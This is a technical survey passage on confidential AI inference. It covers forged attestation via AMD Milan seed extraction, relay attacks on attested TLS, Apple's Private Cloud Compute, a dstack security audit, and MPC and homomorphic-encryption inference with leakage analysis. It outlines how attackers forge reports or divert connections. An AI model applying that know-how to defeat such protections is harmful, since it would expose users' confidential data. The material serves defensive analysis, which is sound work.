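A client that refuses old firmware relies on the report to state the version truthfully. AMD designed its signing keys to guarantee this. Each chip has a secret root seed, set at manufacture, and derives a chain of values from it with a hash function $H$:

$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{i-1} = H(s_i).$$

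Firmware version $v$ receives $s_v$, and its signing key depends on $s_v$. Version 5 can compute $s_4$ by applying $H$ to $s_5$, but it can't compute $s_6$ because nobody knows how to invert $H$. An attacker who breaks version 5 can therefore sign as version 5 or older, but a client that insists on version 6 is safe. AMD repeats the chain for three layers of updatable code.

The scheme fails if anyone learns $s_{255}$. Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC 7413, a chip from Milan, the first SEV-SNP generation. Earlier researchers had obtained such seeds by disturbing a chip's voltage, which requires opening the server, but Shen and Qin used only software. They exploited a flaw in old firmware to run their own code on the Secure Processor, then found that the chip blocks reads of the fuses that store the seed but doesn't properly block writes to them. This let them recover the seed and sign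 a valid report for any firmware version.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse flaw, AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on that first step.

The reply is correct about current firmware, but the host chooses which firmware to install. A cloud company can load an old version, extract the seed once and then sign reports that claim the newest version. The client can guard against old firmware only by checking the version in the report, and a host with the seed can forge that version. An update can't replace the seed because it is fixed in the silicon, and most of the repairs Shen and Qin propose require changes to the chip or its permanent start-up code.

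The result covers only Milan and does not show whether later generations have the same flaw. Since a forged report still identifies the Milan chip it came from, a client can reject all Milan chips. Otherwise, every guarantee in the row fails against a host that owns or rents out even one Milan server, and the attack requires no physical access.

### Diverting an attested connection

A genuine report from a fully patched machine doesn't guarantee that the hospital's note will go to that machine. The hospital connects through TLS, and many designs for *attested TLS* deliver the report during connection setup. Muhammad Usama Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet examined such designs with ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks. They reported their findings in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a thread on the IETF's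 TLS mailing list.

If the report contains only the random number that the hospital sent, an attacker on the network can forward the number to a genuine VM and pass off the VM's report as its own. Adding a hash of the VM's public key, as in the scheme described earlier, stops this as long as the private key stays inside the VM. Sardar (2026) warns that the protection fails if somebody supplies the private key from outside the VM or a bug leaks it. The attacker can then complete the connection as if it were the VM and receive the note. TEE.fail extracted OpenSSL keys, which shows that such a leak is possible even without a bug in the VM's software.

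The public vulnerability record CVE-2026-33697 describes this flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential VMs. According to VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. Someone who steals a server's private key can impersonate it in ordinary TLS too, but clients use attested TLS to learn which machine they have reached, and here the attestation report gives them false confidence that they have reached the right one.

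The repair is to include a value specific to the connection. After the setup, both sides can derive a secret $e$ from it that no other connection shares, and the VM reports

$$\text{report data} = \mathrm{SHA512}(pk \,\|\, n \,\|\, e).$$

An attacker in the middle has one connection to the hospital and another to the genuine VM. The two connections have different values of $e$, so the hospital rejects the forwarded report. The VM can compute $e$ only once the keys exist, so the researchers argue for attestation after the connection is set up.

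Cocos AI credited the researchers in a security advisory and rated the flaw 7.8 out of 10. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) lists measures that reduce the risk, such as updating firmware and requiring certificates from clients, but no complete workaround. The flaw also affected proposed internet standards. In their IETF draft (2026), the researchers record that one vulnerable proposal was withdrawn and argue that its successor still doesn't prevent relaying. In July 2026, Sardar announced five more vulnerabilities that were still in confidential disclosure, three of them rated 9.1.

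Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replied for Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software. He accepts the finding but stresses that the flaw left the hardware's root of trust intact, and he recommends checking a machine's attestation before giving it any secrets. Both points are sound, though Anjuna sells a product that works the way he recommends. For the hospital, the flaw is as bad as a broken chip, because the hospital's note goes to the wrong machine and the answer may come from any model.

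### Evidence of location

Firmware updates and better connection checks can address Fabricked and the relay attack. Physical attacks need other remedies, and most current research on them focuses on verifying where a machine is.

Rezabek and colleagues combine the CPU's report with evidence from a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a separate security component that records hashes of the software a machine starts. The cloud company certifies the TPM's key. The VM puts a hash of that key in its CPU report, and the verifier checks that the report and the TPM evidence describe the same startup. A mismatch suggests that they come from different machines. The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and proved its security against malicious host software in a formal model. AMD's chips currently lack the running record of measurements needed for this comparison.

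Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* states that the design trusts the keys built into the CPU and the TPM. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can write any hash into a forged report, including the hash for a TPM in a rented cloud machine. To detect the forgery, a verifier would also have to check that the chip named in the report belongs to the cloud company.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement as a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. A report forged with a key from a basement server carries that server's identity, which no cloud company has endorsed. The endorsement doesn't cover the host's software, so it doesn't help against attacks like Fabricked. Intel has released a first tool, which so far only extracts the machine identities, according to Benny_Intel,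 a moderator on Intel's forum. The Ritual engineer knew of no AMD equivalent.

The large cloud providers already offer different guarantees, according to the same essay. Google does not sign a statement tying a confidential VM's report to its own data centers, though it is reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure does sign such a statement, but the CPU's measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software instead of the customer's operating system. Amazon signs the reports of its Nitro Enclaves, but these have no memory encryption, so they do not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access.

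### Allow-lists and better encryption

A client can also accept reports only from a fixed list of chips in known locations, so a key stolen from any other chip is useless. After TEE.fail, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. A group of companies runs a registry, also called Proof of Cloud, in which people inspect machines and vouch for them. The Ritual engineer doubts that such inspections can scale, and the registry had no public interface for looking up a machine. A list also goes out of date when an operator sells or moves a server.

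Location evidence and allow-lists both require trusting the data center's owner. Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that the owner's reputation is worth more than anything it could gain by tapping its own servers. This argument is convincing for theft by the company itself, but weaker for a bribed technician, who doesn't bear the damage to the company's reputation, or for a secret government order that the company must obey.

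Replacing deterministic memory encryption would address the cause of these attacks. Intel's older SGX design for personal computers used non-deterministic encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption on servers to support 1 TB, and a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each fills 140 GB. To encrypt data differently at every write, the chip must store a changing value for each block and protect those values against replay, which takes memory and time. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the encryption on existing chips through an update, so they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Programs could scramble their sensitive data before writing it to memory, but this is likely to add substantial overhead.

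The attacks split the earlier row in two, depending on whether the client knows where the machine is:

| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential VM and GPU, location unknown | Malicious host with software reach; relies on current firmware, no Milan chips, a report tied to the connection, a measurement that covers the start-up tables and no undiscovered flaws; leaks sizes, timing and access patterns. Against anyone with a stolen attestation key: none | Same adversary and assumptions; leaks what the answers reveal. Against a stolen key: none, because the key broker accepts the forged report | Same adversary and assumptions, if the measurement fixes weights and configuration. Against a stolen key: none | Same adversary and assumptions; no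 protection against bugs. Against a stolen key: none | The client, before sending the prompt, but a forged report also passes |
| The same, with an owner's endorsement or an allow-list of chips | Also a provider that holds keys stolen from machines elsewhere; relies in addition on the data center's owner to prevent tampering and keep its records current. Against that owner: none | Same as for prompts, if the key broker also checks the endorsement or list | Same as for prompts, if the measurement fixes weights and configuration | Same as for prompts; no protection against bugs | The client, before sending the prompt, if it trusts whoever signed the endorsement or compiled the list |

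## Private inference services and what their users can check

Before trusting a confidential VM, the hospital would need certificates, reference values, minimum firmware versions and evidence of where the machine is. A doctor with a patient's note won't collect these, so several companies build the checks into the software on the user's device. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, compared the published designs of Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, and found that they follow one pattern. The client's software verifies an attestation report, then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the trusted hardware. The company must also publish enough about its software to show what the verified measurement represents.

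### Why a measurement needs a public log

A measurement helps the hospital only if somebody publishes the correct value and inspects the software behind it. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, computer makers shipped Trusted Platform Modules in millions of laptops and servers, but nobody distributed the correct values at scale, so the modules' reports were of little use.

The provider could sign a list of approved measurements, but it could sign a different list for each client. Suppose build A deletes each note after answering, and auditors have inspected it and found nothing wrong. After a secret court order, the provider makes build B, which also copies every note from one hospital, and sends only that hospital a list containing B. The hospital's software verifies that the report and signature are genuine, but the auditors never see B.

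A *transparency log* is a public list whose operator can add entries but not remove them. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* traces the idea to Certificate Transparency, a system created more than a decade ago to record website certificates. The log is a Merkle tree with one leaf per build. An *inclusion* proof shows clients that a build is in the log, just as the neighboring hashes show that a chunk belongs to a committed file of weights. A *consistency* proof shows them that the current log extends an earlier version without changing any old entry.

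If the hospital's software accepts only logged builds, the provider has to enter B in the public log before using it. Anyone watching the log can then ask what B is, and the provider can't erase the entry.

The provider could still show the hospital a private copy of the log that contains B. Both proofs would succeed within that copy, so clients or independent observers have to compare the roots they receive. It helps if another company hosts the log, because the provider would then have to collude with that company to show a private copy. The log records only that a build exists. To find out what the build does, outsiders need access to the software, and someone has to inspect it.

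### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC) describes servers, introduced in 2024, for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The stated threat model includes Apple's own administrators and attackers who have physical access to a server and the skill to extract data while the server is processing it. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attackers from the threat models for their chips.

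The hardware root of trust is the Secure Enclave, a security processor in Apple's own chips. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and all of that code appears in the attestation. Apple left out remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so administrators receive only predefined metrics. The server deletes the data after each request. It also changes its disk encryption keys at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

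The user's device encrypts each request to the keys of particular servers, and only those whose measurements match a release in a public log. Load balancers pass the request on but can't decrypt it. Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of its log entry, or when the relevant update comes out, if that is sooner. A harmful build could therefore serve users for up to 90 days before outsiders could inspect it, although its log entry would remain as evidence.

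Apple publishes the source code for only some of the security-critical parts of Private Cloud Compute, so researchers mostly have to work from binaries. According to SecurityWeek, Apple's research environment lets researchers list releases, check the log's consistency and start a release on a Mac. Apple also offers rewards for reports of flaws in the service's security or privacy claims, as described in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

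To make physical attacks harder, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, seals the server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data center while an outside observer monitors. Apple then certifies the server's keys, and devices send nothing to a server without a valid certificate.

Apple accepts that a skilled attacker might still compromise a few servers, so it tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose data arrives there. The routing information carries no personal identifiers. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address from Apple. Each request also carries a single-use token with an *RSA blind signature*, which shows that the device may use the service without showing whose device it is. In the textbook version, the device picks a random token $m$ and a random number $r$ and sends the signing server

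$$H(m)\, r^e \bmod N,$$

where $(N, e)$ is the public key. The server raises this to its secret exponent $d$ and returns $H(m)^d\, r \bmod N$. The device divides by $r$ and has a valid signature on a token that the server has never seen. When the token later arrives with a request, the server can verify it but can't link it to the device that asked for it.

Each request is also readable by only a few servers. Suppose an attacker controls one server out of 10,000 and each device encrypts its request to five servers chosen at random. The attacker then has a 0.05% chance of being able to decrypt any given request. That protects a single patient's note well, but if the hospital sends 1,000 notes a day, the attacker has a 39% chance each day of being able to decrypt at least one. Relays also don't remove the patient's name from the note itself. According to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a comment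 by a security company, the design also limits the damage from hardware leaks. Apple claims only that an attack broad enough to reach a chosen user would probably be noticed, not that the design would withstand a compromise of the whole system.

### The same service on Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some of its most demanding requests on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only software it has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the GPUs are from the Blackwell generation and that Apple and Google built an open-source host system, which outsiders can inspect.

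The move exposes PCC to attacks like TEE.fail, which forged TDX reports with a stolen key. Where a compromised component could leak user data, Apple's attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone isn't enough to forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of every Google machine in the service, which can serve as an allow-list to reject keys stolen from machines outside the service.

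The system also keeps its attested keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input, so a malicious request that takes over the serving program doesn't reach them directly. These are sensible responses to known attacks, but Apple said it would phase in the protections during a summer preview and publish an updated security guide later in the year. Until outsiders have tested the finished system, users have to trust Apple's description.

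### WhatsApp and Google

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp in confidential VMs. The reference site sysdesign-wiki quotes Meta as saying that the client checks the VM's measurements against a third party's ledger and connects only if they are listed there. Meta also promised to give researchers the VM's binary image.

Trail of Bits audited this design. Gloria Z reports that the audit heavily emphasized incomplete measurements, because feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments can change what a program does. For example, if the measurement doesn't cover a flag that turns on prompt logging, the host could set that flag without changing the measurement. The client would still find the measurement in the ledger, so checking it there would not reveal the change.

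Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models in the cloud on data such as audio, screen content and end-to-end encrypted messages. Google presents it as an extension of the privacy of running a model on the user's own device. Gloria Z notes that Google's design includes protected areas on its TPUs. Because Google supplies the model, the accelerator and the data center, the user's assurance depends heavily on what Google lets outsiders inspect.

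### An open stack and its audit

dstack, an open-source project of Phala Network, is a base on which anyone can build a service. It runs ordinary software containers in an Intel TDX VM and treats the host program that starts the VM as untrusted. Three sets of measurements cover the firmware, the operating system and its settings. Another register holds the hash of a configuration file that names the containers. Because the operating system has a reproducible build, anyone can compute the expected values, even without a TDX machine.

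No manufacturer's phone enforces these checks, so the hospital's own software must verify the report, which arrives inside the service's TLS certificate. The report contains the certificate's public key but isn't tied to one connection, so an attacker with a leaked private key could carry out the relay attack on attested TLS. dstack does not separate requests from identities and leaves that to the service built on it.

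Two consultants from the security company zkSecurity reviewed parts of the code in May and June 2025. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) lists one finding of high severity and seven of medium severity, along with less serious ones. These bear most directly on the hospital:

| Finding | Severity | What could go wrong | Phala's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware built in a mode that trusts the hypervisor | High | The design's main adversary lay inside its trust boundary | Switched to the mode that excludes the hypervisor |
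| Container images not fixed by hash | Medium | Someone could replace the program without changing the measurement | Documentation requires fixed images in production |
| Default key service ignored changes to the configuration | Medium | A host could add a start-up script and read stored secrets | Extended the documentation |
| Encrypted settings not authenticated | Medium | A host could substitute values for settings such as an API key | Extended the documentation; planned an authentication mechanism |
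| Remote-control program left in the production image | Medium | A host that managed to start it could take over the VM | Removed it |
| Program output visible to the host by default | Low | Anything the software printed, possibly including prompts, would leak | Planned to disable it by default in production |
| No check for revoked certificates | Low | Reports signed with keys known to be stolen could pass | Added the check |

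The remaining medium-severity findings were leftover login programs, a way for the host to make the VM copy its own memory, and an incomplete test for debug mode.

A correct attestation report can mislead when container images are not fixed. Suppose the hospital approves a configuration file that asks for the "latest" version of a serving program, and the provider then uploads a new version that copies every prompt. The VM loads the new version at its next start, but the file has not changed, so its hash and the attestation stay the same. Phala responded with a documented requirement, so the hospital still has to read the file and confirm that it names each image by its hash.

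Phala commissioned the audit and addressed several findings in the code. The findings and responses are public. But the consultants examined particular versions, and they recommended separate audits of the key service and of the library that verifies attestation reports. The hospital depends on that library for every check, and two of the findings concerned it.

### Protecting the model owner as well

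Apple's five requirements for PCC all concern user data and don't mention model weights. The design guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers both, but it sets out principles for building such a system and doesn't describe a service in operation.

In the guide's reference design, the program inside the trusted hardware is a generic loader that receives encrypted weights from the model owner and encrypted prompts from the client. The program contains no secrets, so the owner can publish its source code without revealing the model. Whoever compiles the program could still add a function that leaks data, so the guide recommends a reproducible build, which each party can repeat and compare with the published binary. Where that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, or rely on a program that a third party has built and checked.

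The owner must also decide where to keep the key to the weights. The cloud company's key service is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit its access policy and decrypt the weights. The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, but that service then has to verify attestation reports correctly. For the most dangerous models, the guide follows a RAND report and requires that the key never leave the trusted hardware.

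If the owner retires a loader because of a flaw but forgets to cancel its access to the key, an attacker can start the old version and exploit the flaw. A transparency log doesn't prevent this, since the old build stays in the log forever. Clients and key services must also check that a build is still approved.

A product could be called confidential while following only part of this design. In one variant, the service provider decrypts the prompt before passing it to the trusted hardware. This protects the weights from the provider, but not the hospital's note. The guide also makes it optional to let clients audit the software, and a hospital that can't audit it has to trust the model owner.

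### From Apple's evidence to the matrix

Suppose the doctor's iPhone sends the note to PCC on Apple's own servers. The doctor has good evidence that the note stays confidential from the relay, the load balancers and individual administrators, because the phone encrypts it to listed software that researchers can inspect. The evidence that it stays confidential from Apple as a company is weaker. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a hardware key can produce valid reports for any measurement without a genuine chip. Apple designs the chip, certifies the keys and writes the software on the phone that checks the certificates. It could in principle certify a key held on an ordinary server and have that server report a listed build. The outside observer makes this harder, but the doctor can't check what the observer saw.

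Apple says that the request names the desired model and that the server protects model files from tampering in the same way as code. But Apple mentions only code when it promises to publish measurements, so the doctor must rely on Apple's word that the intended model answered. Nothing separately guarantees that the computation is correct, since the published software can contain bugs.

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design has a related gap. Its measurement doesn't cover the weights, because the generic loader receives them after launch.

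| Construction | Prompt and output confidentiality | Weight confidentiality | Right model and configuration | Correct computation | Who can check, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's PCC on Apple servers | Malicious administrator or network attacker; relies on Apple's chips and inspected software; a compromised server can read a small, untargeted share of requests. Against Apple itself: *operator's word* that it certifies only genuine servers | No published guarantee; Apple owns the model and runs the servers | *Operator's word* for the model; the log covers the code | Malicious administrator; relies on the same hardware and software; no protection against bugs | The device, before sending; researchers, up to 90 days after a build enters the log |
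| Service on dstack, with fixed images and a verifying client | Malicious host with software reach; relies on Intel, the audited and unaudited parts of dstack, and containers that don't leak. Against a stolen attestation key: none | Same, if the key service also checks the configuration; leaks what the answers reveal | Same, if the measured files also fix the weights and settings | Same; no protection against bugs | The client, before sending; anyone can rebuild the operating system |
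| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, if built in full | Malicious host or model owner; relies on trusted hardware, an audited loader and decryption only inside that hardware | Malicious host; relies on the same hardware and a key service outside the host's control; leaks what the answers reveal | None for the client unless it gets separate evidence of the weights | Malicious host; relies on the same hardware and loader; no protection against bugs | Client and model owner, before releasing data or keys, if both can audit the source and repeat the build |

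## Inference on encrypted or secret-shared inputs

In every service described so far, a chip computes on the readable note, so the hospital has to trust the chip's maker. Multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption (HE) remove that need because the provider computes on data it can't read. Both are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and most published designs protect the note only from a provider that follows the protocol.

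### Multiplying two numbers that nobody sees

*Secret sharing* splits a number into random parts. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 256, so that 263 counts as 7. To share $x = 7$, the hospital gives party 1 a random number, say 200, and gives party 2 the remaining 63. The two shares add up to 7, but either one alone could belong to any number. The hospital splits $y = 5$ into 100 and 161 in the same way.

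The parties can add $x$ and $y$ without exchanging anything, because each adds its own two shares. Multiplication is harder because the product of two sums contains cross terms such as $200 \times 161$, and neither party holds both factors. The usual solution is a *Beaver triple*, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. The parties receive shares of all three before the computation starts.

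Take $a = 3$, $b = 4$ and $c = 12$. The parties combine their shares of $x - a$ and $y - b$ and so reveal $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 1$. These values say nothing about $x$ and $y$, because $a$ and $b$ are random. Since $x = \alpha + a$ and $y = \beta + b$,

$$xy = c + \alpha b + \beta a + \alpha\beta = 12 + 4\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 1 = 35.$$

Each party applies this formula to its own shares, and only party 1 adds the last term:

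| | $x$ | $y$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Share of $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 130 | 77 | 139 |
| Party 2 | 63 | 161 | 209 | 130 | 191 | 152 |
| Sum, wrapped at 256 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 35 |

A triple can be used safely only once. If the parties used the same $a$ to hide a second number $x'$, the difference between the two revealed values would be $x - x'$.

Real systems wrap around at much larger values and have to handle fractions. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2026) multiplies each number by $2^{13}$ and stores the result as an integer. The product of two such integers has a factor of $2^{26}$, so after every multiplication the parties need another joint step to shift the result back by 13 bits.

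### Computing on ciphertexts

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts the note and keeps the key. Most systems for language models use the CKKS scheme, in which one ciphertext holds a vector, often with 32,768 entries. The server can add two encrypted vectors, multiply them entry by entry, multiply an encrypted vector by an unencrypted one, and rotate an encrypted vector's entries.

These operations are enough for a matrix-vector product. Suppose the server has the weights $\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}$ and an encryption of $(5, 6)$. It multiplies the ciphertext by the main diagonal $(1, 4)$, which gives an encryption of $(5, 24)$. Then it rotates the original ciphertext to get $(6, 5)$ and multiplies that by the other diagonal, $(2, 3)$, which gives $(12, 15)$. The sum is an encryption of $(17, 39)$, the correct product, and the server has read nothing but its own weights.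 For a $d \times d$ matrix with diagonals $w_k$, the formula is

$$Wx = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} w_k \odot \mathrm{rot}(x, k),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Rotations are the slowest operation. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, Zhu and colleagues measured 2.32 milliseconds for a rotation, 0.36 for a multiplication by an unencrypted vector and 0.07 for an addition. While a model generates an answer, the newest token's vector fills only a fraction of a ciphertext. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the spare slots with interleaved copies of the vector, so the product needs far fewer rotations.

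A server can't continue like this indefinitely, because every encryption contains a small random error that grows with each multiplication. In simplified form, decryption returns $\Delta m + e$, where $m$ is the message, $e$ the error and $\Delta$ a fixed scale. With $\Delta = 1{,}000$, the numbers 5 and 6 might become 5,003 and 6,002. Their product is 30,028,006, which represents about 30.028 instead of 30 at the new scale of one million. The server then divides by 1,000 to restore the old scale, which also shrinks the *modulus*, the limit at which the numbers in the ciphertext wrap around, by the same factor. Each multiplication therefore uses up part of the modulus, and once too little is left, another multiplication would destroy the result.

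*Bootstrapping* restores the budget. The server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and obtains a new ciphertext of the same numbers with a large modulus. Kanpak and Unat had to assume that publishing this encrypted key is safe. One bootstrapping takes 18.8 milliseconds on an H100 GPU in *TurboFHE*, by You, Yang and colleagues (2026), but a model needs many. In a breakdown by Zhu and colleagues, bootstrapping accounts for 338 of the 623 seconds that THOR, a purely homomorphic system, takes to run BERT-base, an older text-classification model with 110 million parameters.

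### Why softmax costs more than the matrices

Matrix products take most of the time in ordinary inference. On encrypted or secret-shared inputs, the slow steps are instead softmax, normalization and GELU, as Das, Azad and Saxena explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026). GELU is a smooth function that many models apply to each number between two matrix products. A matrix product takes one round of messages on secret-shared data and uses little of the multiplication budget under encryption. The slow steps need exponentials, divisions, square roots or comparisons, which neither technique supports directly.

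On shared data, even asking whether $x$ is below $-1$ takes several rounds of messages, because neither party can tell from its own share. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecMoE*, approximate GELU in six pieces. The result is 0 up to $-5$, $x$ itself above 3, and one of four quadratic polynomials in between. For every single number, the parties compare $x$ with all five breakpoints, since stopping early would reveal the range that $x$ lies in. For the exponential in softmax they use

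$$e^x \approx \left(1 + \frac{x}{64}\right)^{64},$$

which takes six squarings in a row. For $x = -2$ it gives 0.131, and the correct value is 0.135. Each squaring requires another exchange between the parties. According to Zhang, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *SecureRouter*, functions such as GELU and softmax account for over 77% of the time in secure inference.

Under encryption, the server replaces each function with a polynomial that is accurate only on a chosen interval. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, give a bound for the degree that is sufficient:

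$$d \ge h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}.$$

Here $h$ is half the length of the interval, $\tau$ is the tolerated error, and $C$ and $s$ describe how smooth the function is. Doubling the interval doubles the degree in this bound, and a higher degree uses more of the multiplication budget. A few unusually large values inside the model can therefore slow down the whole computation by widening the interval. Fan and colleagues spread such values over many coordinates and put fixed public tokens in front of the prompt, which keeps the other values smaller.

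They choose the intervals by running the model on general text. They acknowledge that later inputs may fall outside these intervals, so they add safety margins. A hospital should still test such a system on clinical notes, because a polynomial approximation can be badly wrong outside its interval.

Zhu and colleagues also retrain their model for each task so that it works with the approximations. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on two standard language tests and from 72.6% to 70.0% on a third, which has only 277 examples. So the client receives answers from a modified model even when every party is honest.

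### Switching between the two techniques

Hybrid protocols use homomorphic encryption for matrix multiplications and secret sharing for everything else. To switch from encryption to shares, the server subtracts a random vector $r$ from its encryption of a vector $v$ and sends the result to the client. The client decrypts this to get $v - r$, which looks random to the client, while the server keeps $r$. The two now hold shares of $v$ and can compute softmax together. To switch back, the client encrypts its share and sends it to the server, which adds its own.

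A hybrid protocol needs no bootstrapping because the client's new encryption has a full multiplication budget, but the client must stay online and take part in every layer. Each CKKS slot holds a complex number, so Zhu and colleagues halve the traffic of the conversion by putting one vector in the real parts and another in the imaginary parts. On a connection with 100 megabits per second and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, converting two vectors took one second instead of two, and 0.6 seconds when the server also discarded the part of the modulus it no longer needed.

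### Who must not collude

A hybrid protocol between the hospital and the provider involves no third party. Other designs, such as *SecureRouter*, reduce the hospital's computation by having two or three servers hold the shares and run the protocol among themselves. The servers must therefore not collude. If they belong to different companies in one country, a single court could order all the companies to hand over their shares.

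Some two-party systems use a *dealer*, a helper that prepares the random triples. The dealer never sees the note, but it must not collude with either party. In the example above, a dealer that knows $a = 3$ and learns the revealed value 4 can compute $x = 7$.

A purely homomorphic design uses one server, which has no other party to collude with. Yu and colleagues count this among its main advantages. The hospital encrypts the prompt, waits and decrypts the result. Confidentiality depends on the encryption scheme and on the hospital keeping its key secret.

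In a hybrid or purely homomorphic design, the server that runs the model normally holds the weights in readable form. If that server is rented, the cloud company can copy them. Designs that split the weights as well as the inputs between servers avoid this, as long as the servers don't collude.

### What a dishonest party can do

Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume semi-honest parties, 4 allow malicious ones, and 3 don't make their assumption clear. Under the semi-honest assumption, correctness guarantees the client the model's answer, up to approximation error, only if every party follows the protocol.

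Suppose party 2 in the multiplication example adds 10 to its share of the product and returns 162. The hospital reconstructs 45 instead of 35 and has no way to notice. Party 2 can do this without knowing anything about the note. The server in a purely homomorphic design can likewise substitute a smaller model or a prepared answer.

A party that deviates from the protocol may also learn something, because the confidentiality proof assumes it won't deviate. For example, a provider could introduce an error that makes the answer wrong only for certain notes, then watch whether the hospital sends the note again.

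Protocols with *malicious security* detect such changes. In the SPDZ family, the parties hold shares of every value $x$ and of a tag $\kappa x$, where $\kappa$ is a random key that none of them knows. Party 2 could still add 10 to its share of a value, but to pass the final check it would also have to add $10\kappa$ to its share of the tag. It can only guess $\kappa$, so the check almost certainly fails and the hospital rejects the answer. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) reports that protocols that tolerate a malicious majority are about ten times less efficient than those with weaker adversary models. Its own design narrows the gap by adding a semi-honest helper, which must be trusted to follow the protocol.

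Tags also don't stop the provider from entering a different model's weights at the start. The protocol would compute correctly with those weights. To rule this out, the provider would have to show that its input matches a published commitment, for example with a zero-knowledge proof.

### What the protocols reveal by design

The leakage list for Kanpak and Unat's server already contained the model's dimensions, the lengths and the schedule of operations. Fan and colleagues also count the running time as public, and they don't protect the weights, since the Llama model they use is openly available. For an ordinary model, in which every token passes through the same weights, the leakage about the prompt is roughly

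$$L_{\text{dense}}(x) = (\text{architecture},\ n_{\text{in}},\ n_{\text{out}},\ \text{running time}).$$

The client learns the output, which reveals something about the weights. If the client decrypts the scores of all possible tokens to pick the next one itself, it learns more about the weights than it would from an ordinary service.

This list is no longer complete when the architecture changes. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain several alternative sets of weights, the experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. Such models can be large and still fast, because most experts are idle at any moment. But the server in a hybrid protocol multiplies the encrypted data by its own readable weights. If it computes only the chosen expert, as Shen and colleagues point out, it sees which one that was. The leakage function becomes

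$$L_{\text{MoE}}(x) = \big(L_{\text{dense}}(x),\ e_{\ell,t}\ \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and token } t\big),$$

where $e_{\ell,t}$ is the expert that processes token $t$ in layer $\ell$. The additional entries can hold a lot of information. With 128 experts, one choice carries up to 7 bits, so 12 such layers give up to 84 bits per token. Identifying a token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 17. The title of *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) states the consequence, and the paper recommends treating these choices as sensitive output. It doesn't describe how an attacker would extract them from a real service, but in a careless hybrid protocol the server simply receives them.

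Leakage depends on how much detail the server sees. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) distinguishes the router's exact scores, the identities of the chosen experts, and totals of how often each expert was used. Even totals can help identify an input's source. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for encrypted inference on DNA sequences, a coordinating server must receive the number of tokens going to each expert. From these counts alone, a simple classifier identified the source genome of a 1,024-token sequence from among 16 in 54.9% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. Padding the counts so that only one number per layer remained visible reduced accuracy to 8.9%, but the system had to send 1.38 times as much data as without padding. Hiding the counts entirely required 2.71 times as much.

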